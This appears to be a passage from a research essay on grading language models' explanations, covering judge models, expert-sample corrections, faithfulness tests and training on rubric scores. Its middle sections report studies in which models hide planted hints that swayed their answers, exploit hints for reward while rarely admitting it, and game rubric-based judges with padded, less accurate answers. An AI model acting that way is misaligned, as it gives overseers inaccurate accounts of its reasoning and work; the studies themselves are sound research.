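In machine learning, every judge preferred the trained model, though Claude did so only barely. In the other two fields, Claude clearly preferred the original model, while GPT-5 and Gemini preferred the trained one. Experts compared plans only in machine learning, so we don't know which judges were right in the other two fields. Claude agreed poorly with the experts in machine learning, which is a reason to trust it less, but it might do better in medicine.

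Changing only the prompt can also affect how well a model's grading matches that of experts. On HealthBench, Han and Kim found that grading with the official prompt agreed less well with physicians than grading with the criteria alone (macro F1 of 0.62 against 0.68), even though the official prompt asks for an explanation before the verdict. A published score therefore needs to include the judge's name, exact version and prompt. When an evaluator replaces the judge, the new one has to re-mark the old explanations before anyone can say that models have improved.

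### Using a few expert marks to correct many automated ones

Evaluators don't have to choose between an unreliable judge and a huge bill for experts. They can have the judge mark everything and the experts mark a random sample, then use the sample to estimate how far off the judge is. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues developed this approach in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. For an average score, the basic formula is

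estimate = judge's average on all answers + average of (expert's mark − judge's mark) in the sample

The perovskite study provides real numbers for an example. Without a key, Opus marked 66.4% of the answers from one system as right. This was the system that could query a database, and its true accuracy was 52.6%. Suppose experts check 100 of its 755 answers. At the error rates in the study, they should find about 22 wrong answers that the judge accepted and 8 right answers that it rejected. The average difference is (8 − 22) / 100 = −0.14, so the estimate is

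0.664 − 0.14 = 0.524

which is very close to the truth. Unlike the correction for CGBench's match rates, this formula does not divide by a small number, so a weak judge can't inflate the errors in the same way.

A weak judge still doesn't save any work. In the example, it disagrees with the experts on 30 of the 100 answers, and the margin of error is about ten points either way, slightly worse than using the 100 expert marks alone. If it had disagreed on only four, the margin would have been about four points. Later versions of the method give an unreliable judge less weight, so adding it does little harm. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt showed in 2025 that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, this kind of correction can at best halve the number of expert marks needed.

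Fiedler's warning about the earlier correction also applies here, so the sample has to come from the same system as the scores. Across all six perovskite systems, Opus reported 23.0% instead of 20.4%, an error of 2.6 points. Subtracting 2.6 from the database system's 66.4% would leave it at 63.8%, still 11 points too high. To compare three models' explanations, an evaluator therefore needs a sample from each model. The experts shouldn't know which model wrote which explanation.

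Prediction-powered inference corrects an average but leaves the individual marks unchanged. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the individual marks as well. They turned each rubric into a fixed checklist and made the judge support its verdicts with evidence from the text, which a program could partly verify. They then used 200 texts with human scores to learn how the judge's verdicts translated into human marks. On student essays, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human markers rose from 0.46 to 0.71, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. But when one small Llama model judged summaries, a simpler checklist did better.

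If a genetics laboratory relies on individual explanations, its expert's time may be better spent on the doubtful cases than on a random sample. Deng and colleagues found that, with five categories, accepting the judge's marks only when its runs nearly all agreed raised its accuracy from 59.3% to 64.1% but left 46% of the answers for people to mark.

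## Does a good explanation show that the model reasoned well?

Even a perfect grader can mark only what the model wrote, and a language model can reach an answer one way and explain it another. Critics therefore object that a high explanation score may reflect good writing and show little about the reasoning. In the phenylketonuria example, a model could recall PS3_Supporting from its training data and only then look for the 20% activity in the paper. Its explanation would be correct but unfaithful, because the model would have given the same code if the paper had reported 90%.

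### Tests with planted hints

Researchers usually can't see what led a model to its answer, so they introduce a possible cause themselves by adding a hint to the question. If the model switches to the hinted answer but its explanation doesn't mention the hint, the explanation has left out something that affected the answer.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. For instance, they arranged the answers to example questions in a pattern or attributed a suggested answer to an expert. These cues swayed the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations didn't mention the cues, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied a similar test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion and apparently leaked answers. When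 a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning trace mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

Young repeated the test on 12 open models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and 41,832 runs. The share of traces that acknowledged an influential hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so some reasoning models acknowledge such hints far more often than the two in the 2025 study did. The rates also depend on the classification method, since three methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same texts. For hints from a professor, the kappa for agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06.

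Those rates mainly describe traces, but an evaluator who grades explanations reads the text after the trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint.

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

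The answers left out the hint in about two-thirds of cases. GPT-OSS-120B's answers never mentioned it in 819 cases, although 93% of its traces did. These figures are rough because a program searched for keywords such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear for other reasons, especially in a long trace. An answer may also omit the hint simply because it is short.

Medical questions give similar results. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 exam questions with a hint that named a wrong option. The models chose that option 74 to 85% of the time. Claude 4.1 Opus mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did. The models were much less sensitive to position, and did not start to favour option B when it was the correct answer to every example question.

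In another test, the team asked each model to quote the part of the question that supported each step of its reasoning, then hid the quoted parts one at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. This is weak evidence for the team's interpretation that the models had made up their reasons afterwards, because a doctor who bases a diagnosis on five findings will often keep it after losing one of them. The team also reports that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. However, ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers to correct, and across all the questions the removals slightly lowered every model's accuracy.

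Researchers have since made the hint test stricter. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to reason more faithfully, uses only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint. The hints all point to wrong answers, and the questions have no listed options, so a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance. But the test still covers only causes that researchers planted. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that faithfulness tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

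*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between whether a model's answer was correct and whether its reasoning was faithful. It did find that models were less faithful in their final step when they were less certain of the answer, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.80.

### How an idea arises and why it is right

Defenders of explanation grading can reply that scientists have long judged a claim by the argument for it, regardless of how the idea arose. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how a thinker arrives at an idea, which he called the context of discovery, from how the thinker defends it to others, which he called the context of justification. He assigned discovery to psychology and justification to the theory of knowledge.

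The chemist August Kekulé, for example, said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Other chemists had good reason to accept the ring because it explained why replacing any one of benzene's hydrogen atoms gives the same product, whereas the daydream gave them no reason to accept it.

By this standard, an explanation for PS3_Supporting is good if the altered enzyme had 20% of normal activity and the panel's rules assign that code to such a result. It doesn't matter whether the model got the code from memory and found the evidence afterwards. Curators often work that way, so it would be odd to hold a model's explanation to a stricter standard than theirs.

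Critics of the distinction, including the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, have found it hard to apply to the way scientists actually work. One difficulty is that the origin of a claim can affect how strong the evidence for it is. Suppose a researcher runs 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, and reports only one that "worked". Even if there is no real effect, the chance of at least one such result is

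1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The published argument would look the same as if the researcher had planned only that analysis. A model that drafts several explanations and presents the most convincing one creates a similar problem. With the TP53 variant, it could cite the one laboratory study that found no loss of function and ignore the other two. A reader can catch this by looking up the other studies, but not from the explanation alone. The reply therefore works only if readers can check the evidence and find what the explanation omits.

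Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) make a similar distinction in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*. Their review is about grading the reasoning that a response expresses, and they recommend testing faithfulness in a separate experiment. They argue that a checklist can't measure both, because a model can state correct and complete reasons that did not cause its answer. The only direct clinical test of faithfulness they identified was the one by Afolabi and colleagues.

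### Two uses for an explanation

Whether an explanation needs to be faithful to the model's reasoning depends on its use. A curator who asks a model to draft a ClinGen record needs an explanation that is correct and that other geneticists can check against the paper. A draft that meets both requirements is just as useful whether the model started from the measurement or from a lucky guess.

A laboratory may plan to run the model on thousands of variants and read only some of the explanations. Those explanations must also be faithful, because the laboratory will use them as evidence of how the model will behave on the other variants. A model that has memorized published codes may explain them very well and still fail on a variant that nobody has classified.

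The laboratory could test this by changing the 20% in the paper to 95%. Under the panel's later rules, a model that relies on the measurement should switch from PS3_Supporting to BS3_Supporting. A model that relies on memory will probably keep its original code.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this kind of experiment in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). An AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour in another model, suggests a cause, and edits the prompt to see whether the behaviour changes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code would produce. The code used the names "max" and "min" misleadingly. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the agent changed the names to "a" and "b".

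An investigation costs about one or two dollars, so a laboratory could afford many. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured results as ground truth, because the agent's written explanations are often compelling but may be partly wrong. They also tried three tools that interpret a model's internal activity, but none helped another model predict which edits would change the behaviour any better than it could from the transcript alone.

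A model that answers one question well may still fail on a close variant. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) describes how a model can answer a question correctly, rewrite it so that "none of the above" becomes the right option, and then get its own rewritten question wrong. A laboratory therefore needs to test a model on a range of new cases, even if it explained the old ones well.

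### Why readers accept weak explanations

Using explanations as scientific products depends on readers noticing bad ones. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2008 study in which Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested how well people do this. Participants read about findings in psychology and rated explanations of them. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants saw versions that also mentioned brain scans and frontal lobe circuitry, which added nothing to either explanation.

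The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups rated the good explanations higher than the bad ones. The irrelevant neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and students, but not to the experts. It made the good explanations less satisfying to the experts.

Most early attempts to repeat this finding failed, according to Scurich and Shniderman (2014) in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*. In their own experiments, people found the same neuroscience persuasive only when it supported their existing beliefs. Weisberg's team had not tested the related claim that brain images are especially persuasive, and Farah and Hook found little support for it in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*.

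Later evidence supports the original finding about text. Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis of 60 experiments, with about 13,800 participants, found a small but clear effect among laypeople. Väth and colleagues also found it in an online study of 430 people, mostly among those with less expertise. In their classroom exercise, 887 students instead gave the highest ratings to the good explanation without neuroscience. But that exercise used only one of the 18 findings, and ratings in the online study varied a lot from one finding to another.

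Readers rated bad explanations not much lower than good ones, which is a more worrying result for anyone who grades explanations. On a scale from −3 to 3, the online participants gave good explanations an average of 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, even though the bad ones explained nothing. The study also found no clear evidence that experts were better than other people at telling them apart.

A fluent writer could exploit other weaknesses in readers without explaining anything. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (2018) cites evidence that people prefer explanations that are longer, list more causes, or add an empty label. In genetics, such an explanation might read, "Structural analysis of the catalytic domain indicates that the variant is harmful because it impairs the enzyme." It sounds technical but gives no measurement and mostly repeats the conclusion.

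There is less evidence about how people read language models' explanations. In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate three models' replies to 30 health questions from an online forum. The physicians rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness, while the laypeople rated all three models about equally. This suggests that lay ratings are a poor way to find the more accurate model. It doesn't show that the models misled the laypeople, because the physicians found almost no invented facts in the replies and the two groups rated different qualities.

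A reference explanation may help readers, as it seems to have helped the graders who compared GPT-4V's explanations with an expert's. An evaluator can also test graders by adding an irrelevant technical sentence to some explanations. If those explanations score higher, the graders are probably rewarding plausibility. The same test works for judge models.

### What happens when models train on the scores

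Developers can also use explanation scores to train models through reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model therefore learns to do whatever raises the judge's score, even if that doesn't make the response better.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B judging its answers against rubrics. A panel of three leading models checked the results. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the share of criteria newly marked as met at each stage that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

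But the stronger judge didn't solve the problem. When the panel compared medical responses using the rubrics, it preferred the model trained with that judge on 85.8% of the prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

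What the rubrics rewarded probably contributed to this. In a sample of 500, about 90% of the weight went to including something, and less than 9% went to being accurate or avoiding unwanted content. The LifeSciBench rubric for the cervical tumour had a similar imbalance. This imbalance may inflate some scores when a rubric is used only for testing, but in training it encourages the model to add more and more material. Language models did all of the judging, so experts might not have seen the same decline.

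Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar pattern and a partial remedy. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model score the same responses. In the medical run, the score given by the stronger model peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The remedy was to ignore a random selection of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no particular criterion was sure to be rewarded. In the science run, ignoring about half of the criteria raised the stronger model's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. The score still ended 16.4 points below its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the remedy.

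Training on rubrics can still be worthwhile. In the 2025 study of research plans, experts usually preferred the trained model's plan.

Labels have the same weakness when models are trained on them. A model may score well because the test questions were in its training data. Balepur and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3's training data included 45% of the test set of RACE, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Rewarding only right answers can also teach a model to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Young's *Lie to Me* reports that when the Anthropic team's training led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so in less than 2% of their traces.

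Label-only rewards also reinforce bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 solutions to maths problems. In solutions with a right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, but a label-only reward would still encourage them. It would also discourage the 49.9% of steps that were correct in solutions with a wrong answer.

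The team's alternative scores each step against a rubric, separately from the answer. On problems from a 2025 maths competition, 46.7% of solutions from a model trained this way had a right answer and no wrong steps, compared with 34.5% for a model trained with one rubric score per solution. The team calls this percentage the "Faithful Reasoning Rate", but it doesn't measure whether the steps led the model to its answer.

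Training for faithfulness itself is at an earlier stage. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and they improved even on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. Training the models to explain their behaviour in free text had weaker, mixed results.

An explanation score is easier to trust if the developer did not use the test explanations or the judge to train the model. ClinGen's notes are public, so any developer can train a model on them, and GPT-4o may have picked up some of the curators' style even from the 30 examples in CGBench's prompts. But ClinGen's panels keep publishing new classifications, so an evaluator could test each model on variants that the panels classified after its training ended, and use a judge that the developer did not train with.

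## What do explanation scores add once the labels are known?

When a benchmark already has labels, grading explanations is worthwhile only if it gives evaluators information that label scores don't. An explanation score could change a decision, such as which model a laboratory uses. It could also predict something that the label score doesn't, such as results on new variants, errors in use, or the time a curator saves. Psychologists call this incremental validity, meaning how much a new test improves on predictions based on existing tests.

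They often measure it with R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a set of scores accounts for. Let r_L be the correlation between the label score and the outcome, r_E the correlation between the explanation score and the outcome, and r_LE the correlation between the two scores. Together, the scores account for

R² = (r_L² + r_E² − 2 × r_L × r_E × r_LE) / (1 − r_LE²)

Suppose that r_L is 0.6 and r_E is 0.5 (invented values). The label score alone then accounts for 36% of the variation. Adding the explanation score raises this to only 37% if the two scores correlate at 0.9, but to 44% if they correlate at 0.4.

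A low correlation between explanation scores and label accuracy doesn't show that the explanation scores add useful information, because random numbers would also correlate poorly with accuracy. The weak link between expert alignment and accuracy in T-FIX therefore leaves open whether alignment measures something useful. Testing this requires comparing both scores with another outcome that matters.

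### Do explanation scores change the ranking of models?

Explanation scores sometimes add information beyond the labels, but the reason can be trivial. In *SciVQR* (2026), Guo, Lin and colleagues tested models on 3,254 questions with images from six sciences. Experts had written solutions for 46% of the questions. For a subset of these, GPT-4o compared each model's reasoning with the expert's solution and scored it out of 10 on five qualities. The table compares GPT-4o with MiMo-VL-7B, a small open model trained for reasoning.

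| Measure | MiMo-VL-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 69.2% | 60.7% |
| Agreement with the expert's steps | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Relevant information | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Lack of repetition | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Lack of invented steps | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Lack of missing steps | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Average of the five qualities | 5.6 | 6.2 |

MiMo got more answers right than GPT-4o but had a lower average reasoning score. Repetition alone accounts for the reversal, and without it MiMo would lead 6.1 to 5.8. A reader may well prefer GPT-4o's shorter text, but these scores don't show that its scientific reasoning was better, especially since GPT-4o was judging its own work.

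A second reversal in the study is more convincing. OpenAI's o1 got slightly fewer answers right than Gemini 2.5 Flash (77.2% against 79.3%), but its explanations scored higher on all five qualities. However, OpenAI also made the judge, so a shared style may have raised o1's scores. Across the nine models with both scores, the rankings by accuracy and by explanation quality mostly agree (rank correlation of about 0.89).

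The rankings differ far more in medicine. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) collected 500 difficult questions and had physicians write out the reasoning for each. Medical experts then counted how many of the necessary steps appeared in each model's explanation. MedGemma-27B, an open medical model, included the most steps, 76%, but answered only 38% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had the best accuracy, 69%, but included fewer of the steps.

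A hospital would pick MedGemma if it chose by explanation score, but o3 if it chose by labels. The study doesn't show which choice would serve patients better. Like reasoning recall, the explanation score doesn't penalise bad steps, so a model can score highly and still give a wrong answer. MedGemma's measured accuracy may also be too low, because a program extracted the answers by looking for fixed patterns in the text and could have missed some correct ones.

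### Do they predict anything that labels don't?

Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Filtered Reasoning Score*. They gave nine open models questions from six benchmarks in mathematics, science and common sense, and collected 16 reasoning traces for each question. GPT-4o-mini scored samples of the traces for consistency, flow, usefulness and factual accuracy.

The researchers also estimated how confident a model was in each trace from the probabilities it assigned to its own words. Their filtered score is the average quality of the 10% of traces in which the model was most confident. They used this filter because many systems generate several answers and show the user the one with the highest confidence.

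To test whether choosing by confidence helped, they then compared the quality of a model's most confident trace with that of a random trace for the same question. The table shows how well four scores predicted the gain in quality across the 54 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Score | Correlation with the gain |
|---|---|
| Filtered reasoning score | 0.49 |
| Accuracy on the most confident traces | 0.20 |
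| Ordinary reasoning score | 0.01 |
| Accuracy | −0.13 |

The filtered score predicted something that accuracy missed, and the correlation was still 0.37 when a judge from another company, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the outcome. But the outcome is a score for reasoning, not a count of right answers or good decisions. The filtered score also has an advantage because it and the outcome both depend on the quality of confident traces. The ordinary reasoning score, which is closer to what most benchmarks report, predicted nothing.

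Predicting results on other benchmarks would be more useful. Pathak and colleagues report that a model's filtered score on one benchmark has an average correlation of 0.42 with its accuracy on the others. They don't report the same correlation for accuracy, but it can be calculated from their tables. It is about 0.40 when each model gives its single most likely answer, and about 0.61 when it answers with some randomness, as it did for the reasoning scores. In the second case, the correlation for the ordinary reasoning score is about 0.53. With only nine models, these differences could easily be due to chance, but they give no sign that explanation scores predict new results better than labels do.

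The study has better evidence for another benefit, which is that reasoning scores are more stable than accuracy. When the researchers varied the prompts and settings, the ranking of models by ordinary reasoning score changed less (average rank correlation of 0.72) than the ranking by accuracy (0.49). In a test of 25 questions, accuracy typically varied by about nine points from sample to sample, and the reasoning score by less than four. A score with many possible values gives more information about each answer than a right-or-wrong mark, so evaluators may need fewer questions, though this helps only if the score measures what they want to measure.

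Explanation scores may also be harder to inflate through memorisation than label scores. Zhou's team took their questions from public datasets and estimated that MedGemma had seen about a quarter of them in training. On 200 questions that showed no sign of having been seen, MedGemma's accuracy fell notably, while its reasoning score hardly changed. The physicians had written the reference reasoning for this study, so the models could not have memorised it. Fresh questions would also prevent memorisation, if experts can keep writing them.

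### Are better explanations more useful?

*Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (2022), by Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues, directly tested how useful explanations are to another model. Small GPT-2 models wrote explanations for multiple-choice questions about everyday life. A second small model, BERT, then read each question with its explanations and chose an answer. One version of GPT-2 had learned only to write explanations, while the other had learned to write them and judge the answers at the same time.

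| Explanations | Similarity to human ones | Rated as valid | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33.8% |
| GPT-2, explanations only | 0.311 | 28.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-2, both tasks | 0.250 | 10.7% | 46.8% |
| Human | – | 49.0% | 94.5% |

Explanations from either version helped, but the better ones helped no more than the worse ones. One question was how an archaeologist felt on seeing artefacts he knew were fake, and "painful memories" was a wrong option. The first version produced the sensible explanation that painful memories are not a feeling. The second produced the nonsensical claim that a person "in fear of being embarrassed is called a bad person". Kunz and colleagues suggest that such nonsense may still help because words like "embarrassed" are clues to better answers.

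The human explanations helped a great deal, although people had rated only half of them as valid. Some simply said that an option was not correct, so an explanation can score high for usefulness by revealing the answer.

These models are now far out of date, and nonsense would not help a geneticist as it may have helped BERT. The experiment is still a warning that evaluators have to measure an explanation's resemblance to an expert's text separately from its usefulness to a reader.

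None of these studies measured whether scientists made better decisions when given higher-scoring explanations. Training on doctors' reasons made small models more accurate, which shows that the reasons are useful for training but not that they are useful for grading. Groth and colleagues want to use explanation quality as a proxy for performance, but they leave it to future work to check whether their method matches what the people affected regard as quality. That check would still measure people's opinions of the system rather than its accuracy.

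A laboratory could run a more informative test on cases where the labels are already known. Suppose a model gives the right code for 100 variants, with a sound explanation for 70 of them and an unsound one for 30. The laboratory then changes the key measurement in each paper, as in the earlier example where 20% activity becomes 95%, and runs the model again. If the model gives the correct new code in 60 of the 70 cases (86%) but only 12 of the 30 (40%), the explanation scores help predict where the model will fail. The original label scores could not do this, because every label was right. If the two rates are about equal, the laboratory need not pay to have explanations graded. This test needs only one model, whereas a correlation between models needs many.

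### Three ways to combine the scores

An evaluator with both scores can choose to count a case as correct only when the label and the explanation are both right. This suits a curator who wants drafts that are ready to use, but it hides the difference between a model that explained the experiment correctly but chose the wrong code and one that got both wrong.

Adding the label and explanation scores gives partial credit, but someone has to decide how much each counts. In SciVQR, with reasoning put on the same 100-point scale as accuracy, MiMo scores 69 for answers and 56 for reasoning, while GPT-4o scores 61 and 62. MiMo ranks higher if both parts count equally, but GPT-4o overtakes it if reasoning counts for more than about 59% of the total. Equal weights also give a right label with a bad explanation the same score as a wrong label with a good one, and few geneticists would find those equally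 useful.

The third option is to report the scores side by side, preferably as a count of all four combinations. Readers can then calculate whichever combined score suits their purpose. The drawback is that there may be no single winner, as with o3 and MedGemma.

### How grading only the right answers can mislead

Unlike all three, CGBench's match rate leaves out the cases a model labels incorrectly, so two models can be graded on different cases. The invented results below, for two models given the same 100 cases, show how this affects the comparison.

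| | Model A: sound explanation | Model A: unsound | Model B: sound explanation | Model B: unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 48 | 12 | 67 | 23 |
| Wrong label | 4 | 36 | 3 | 7 |

Among the cases with right labels, Model A's explanations are sound in 48 of 60 (80%) and Model B's in 67 of 90 (74%). Model A therefore seems to explain better. Now suppose that half of the cases are easy and half are hard:

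| Cases | Model A: right labels | Of those, sound | Model B: right labels | Of those, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 50 | 45 (90%) | 50 | 47 (94%) |
| 50 hard | 10 | 3 (30%) | 40 | 20 (50%) |

Model B explains both easy and hard cases better than Model A. Its overall rate is lower only because it labels many more of the hard cases correctly, and those are harder to explain. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Model A benefits from mislabeling hard cases because they are then excluded from its explanation score.

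Counting a case only when both the label and the explanation are right avoids the problem, because every model is then scored out of the same 100 cases. Model B leads by 67 to 48 on this measure. An evaluator who mainly wants to compare explanations could instead use only the cases that both models labelled correctly, but these will mostly be easy.

CGBench's published figures allow a rough version of the first correction. Without examples in the prompt, Llama 4 had a higher match rate than GPT-4o (53.4% against 48.6%), but GPT-4o chose the right code slightly more often (in 38.3% of answers against 36.1%). Multiplying the two rates for each model gives about 19% for both, so Llama 4's lead disappears. With 30 examples, GPT-4o's combined rate rises to 33%. All these figures still include the judge model's errors.

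### What expert grading costs

The best published figures for grading time come from Zhou's study, where experts needed an average of 3,708 minutes to grade explanations for the 500 questions. That appears to be the time for one model's answers, which would mean about 7.4 minutes per explanation. GPT-4o-mini did the same work in 52 minutes for $0.80.

The table applies these rates to a test of three models on 300 cases, or 900 explanations. Zhou and colleagues give no pay rate, so the cost is based on an assumed $100 an hour for an expert.

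| Method | Expert time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| A program checks the labels | None | Almost nothing |
| A judge model grades every explanation | None | $1.40 |
| A judge model grades all, and one expert grades 100 per model | 37 hours | $3,700 |
| One expert grades every explanation | 111 hours | $11,100 |
| Two experts grade every explanation | 223 hours | $22,300 |

The third row is the cheapest option that allows a correction for the judge's errors. Relying on the second row alone would be risky, and the low price also depends on earlier work by experts. When GPT-4o-mini had the physicians' reasoning steps, its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the model it was grading. Without those steps, the correlation was between 0.01 and 0.27. The table leaves out the cost of writing reference explanations. ClinGen's curators have already written theirs,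 but a new field would have to pay for this work.

Grading a genetics explanation could also take longer than 7.4 minutes, because the grader may need to find the experiment in the paper. For a model that is right half the time, grading only the explanations for correct labels would cut the grading time by about half, but it would bring back the problem of comparing different cases.

An evaluator can avoid more expert grading by checking the labels first. If one model gets 90% of the codes right and another 60%, a laboratory will probably choose the first regardless of their explanations, unless it suspects that the first has memorised the answers. Expert grading is most likely to affect a decision when the label scores are close, or when the laboratory has already chosen a model and must decide how much of its work a curator should check.
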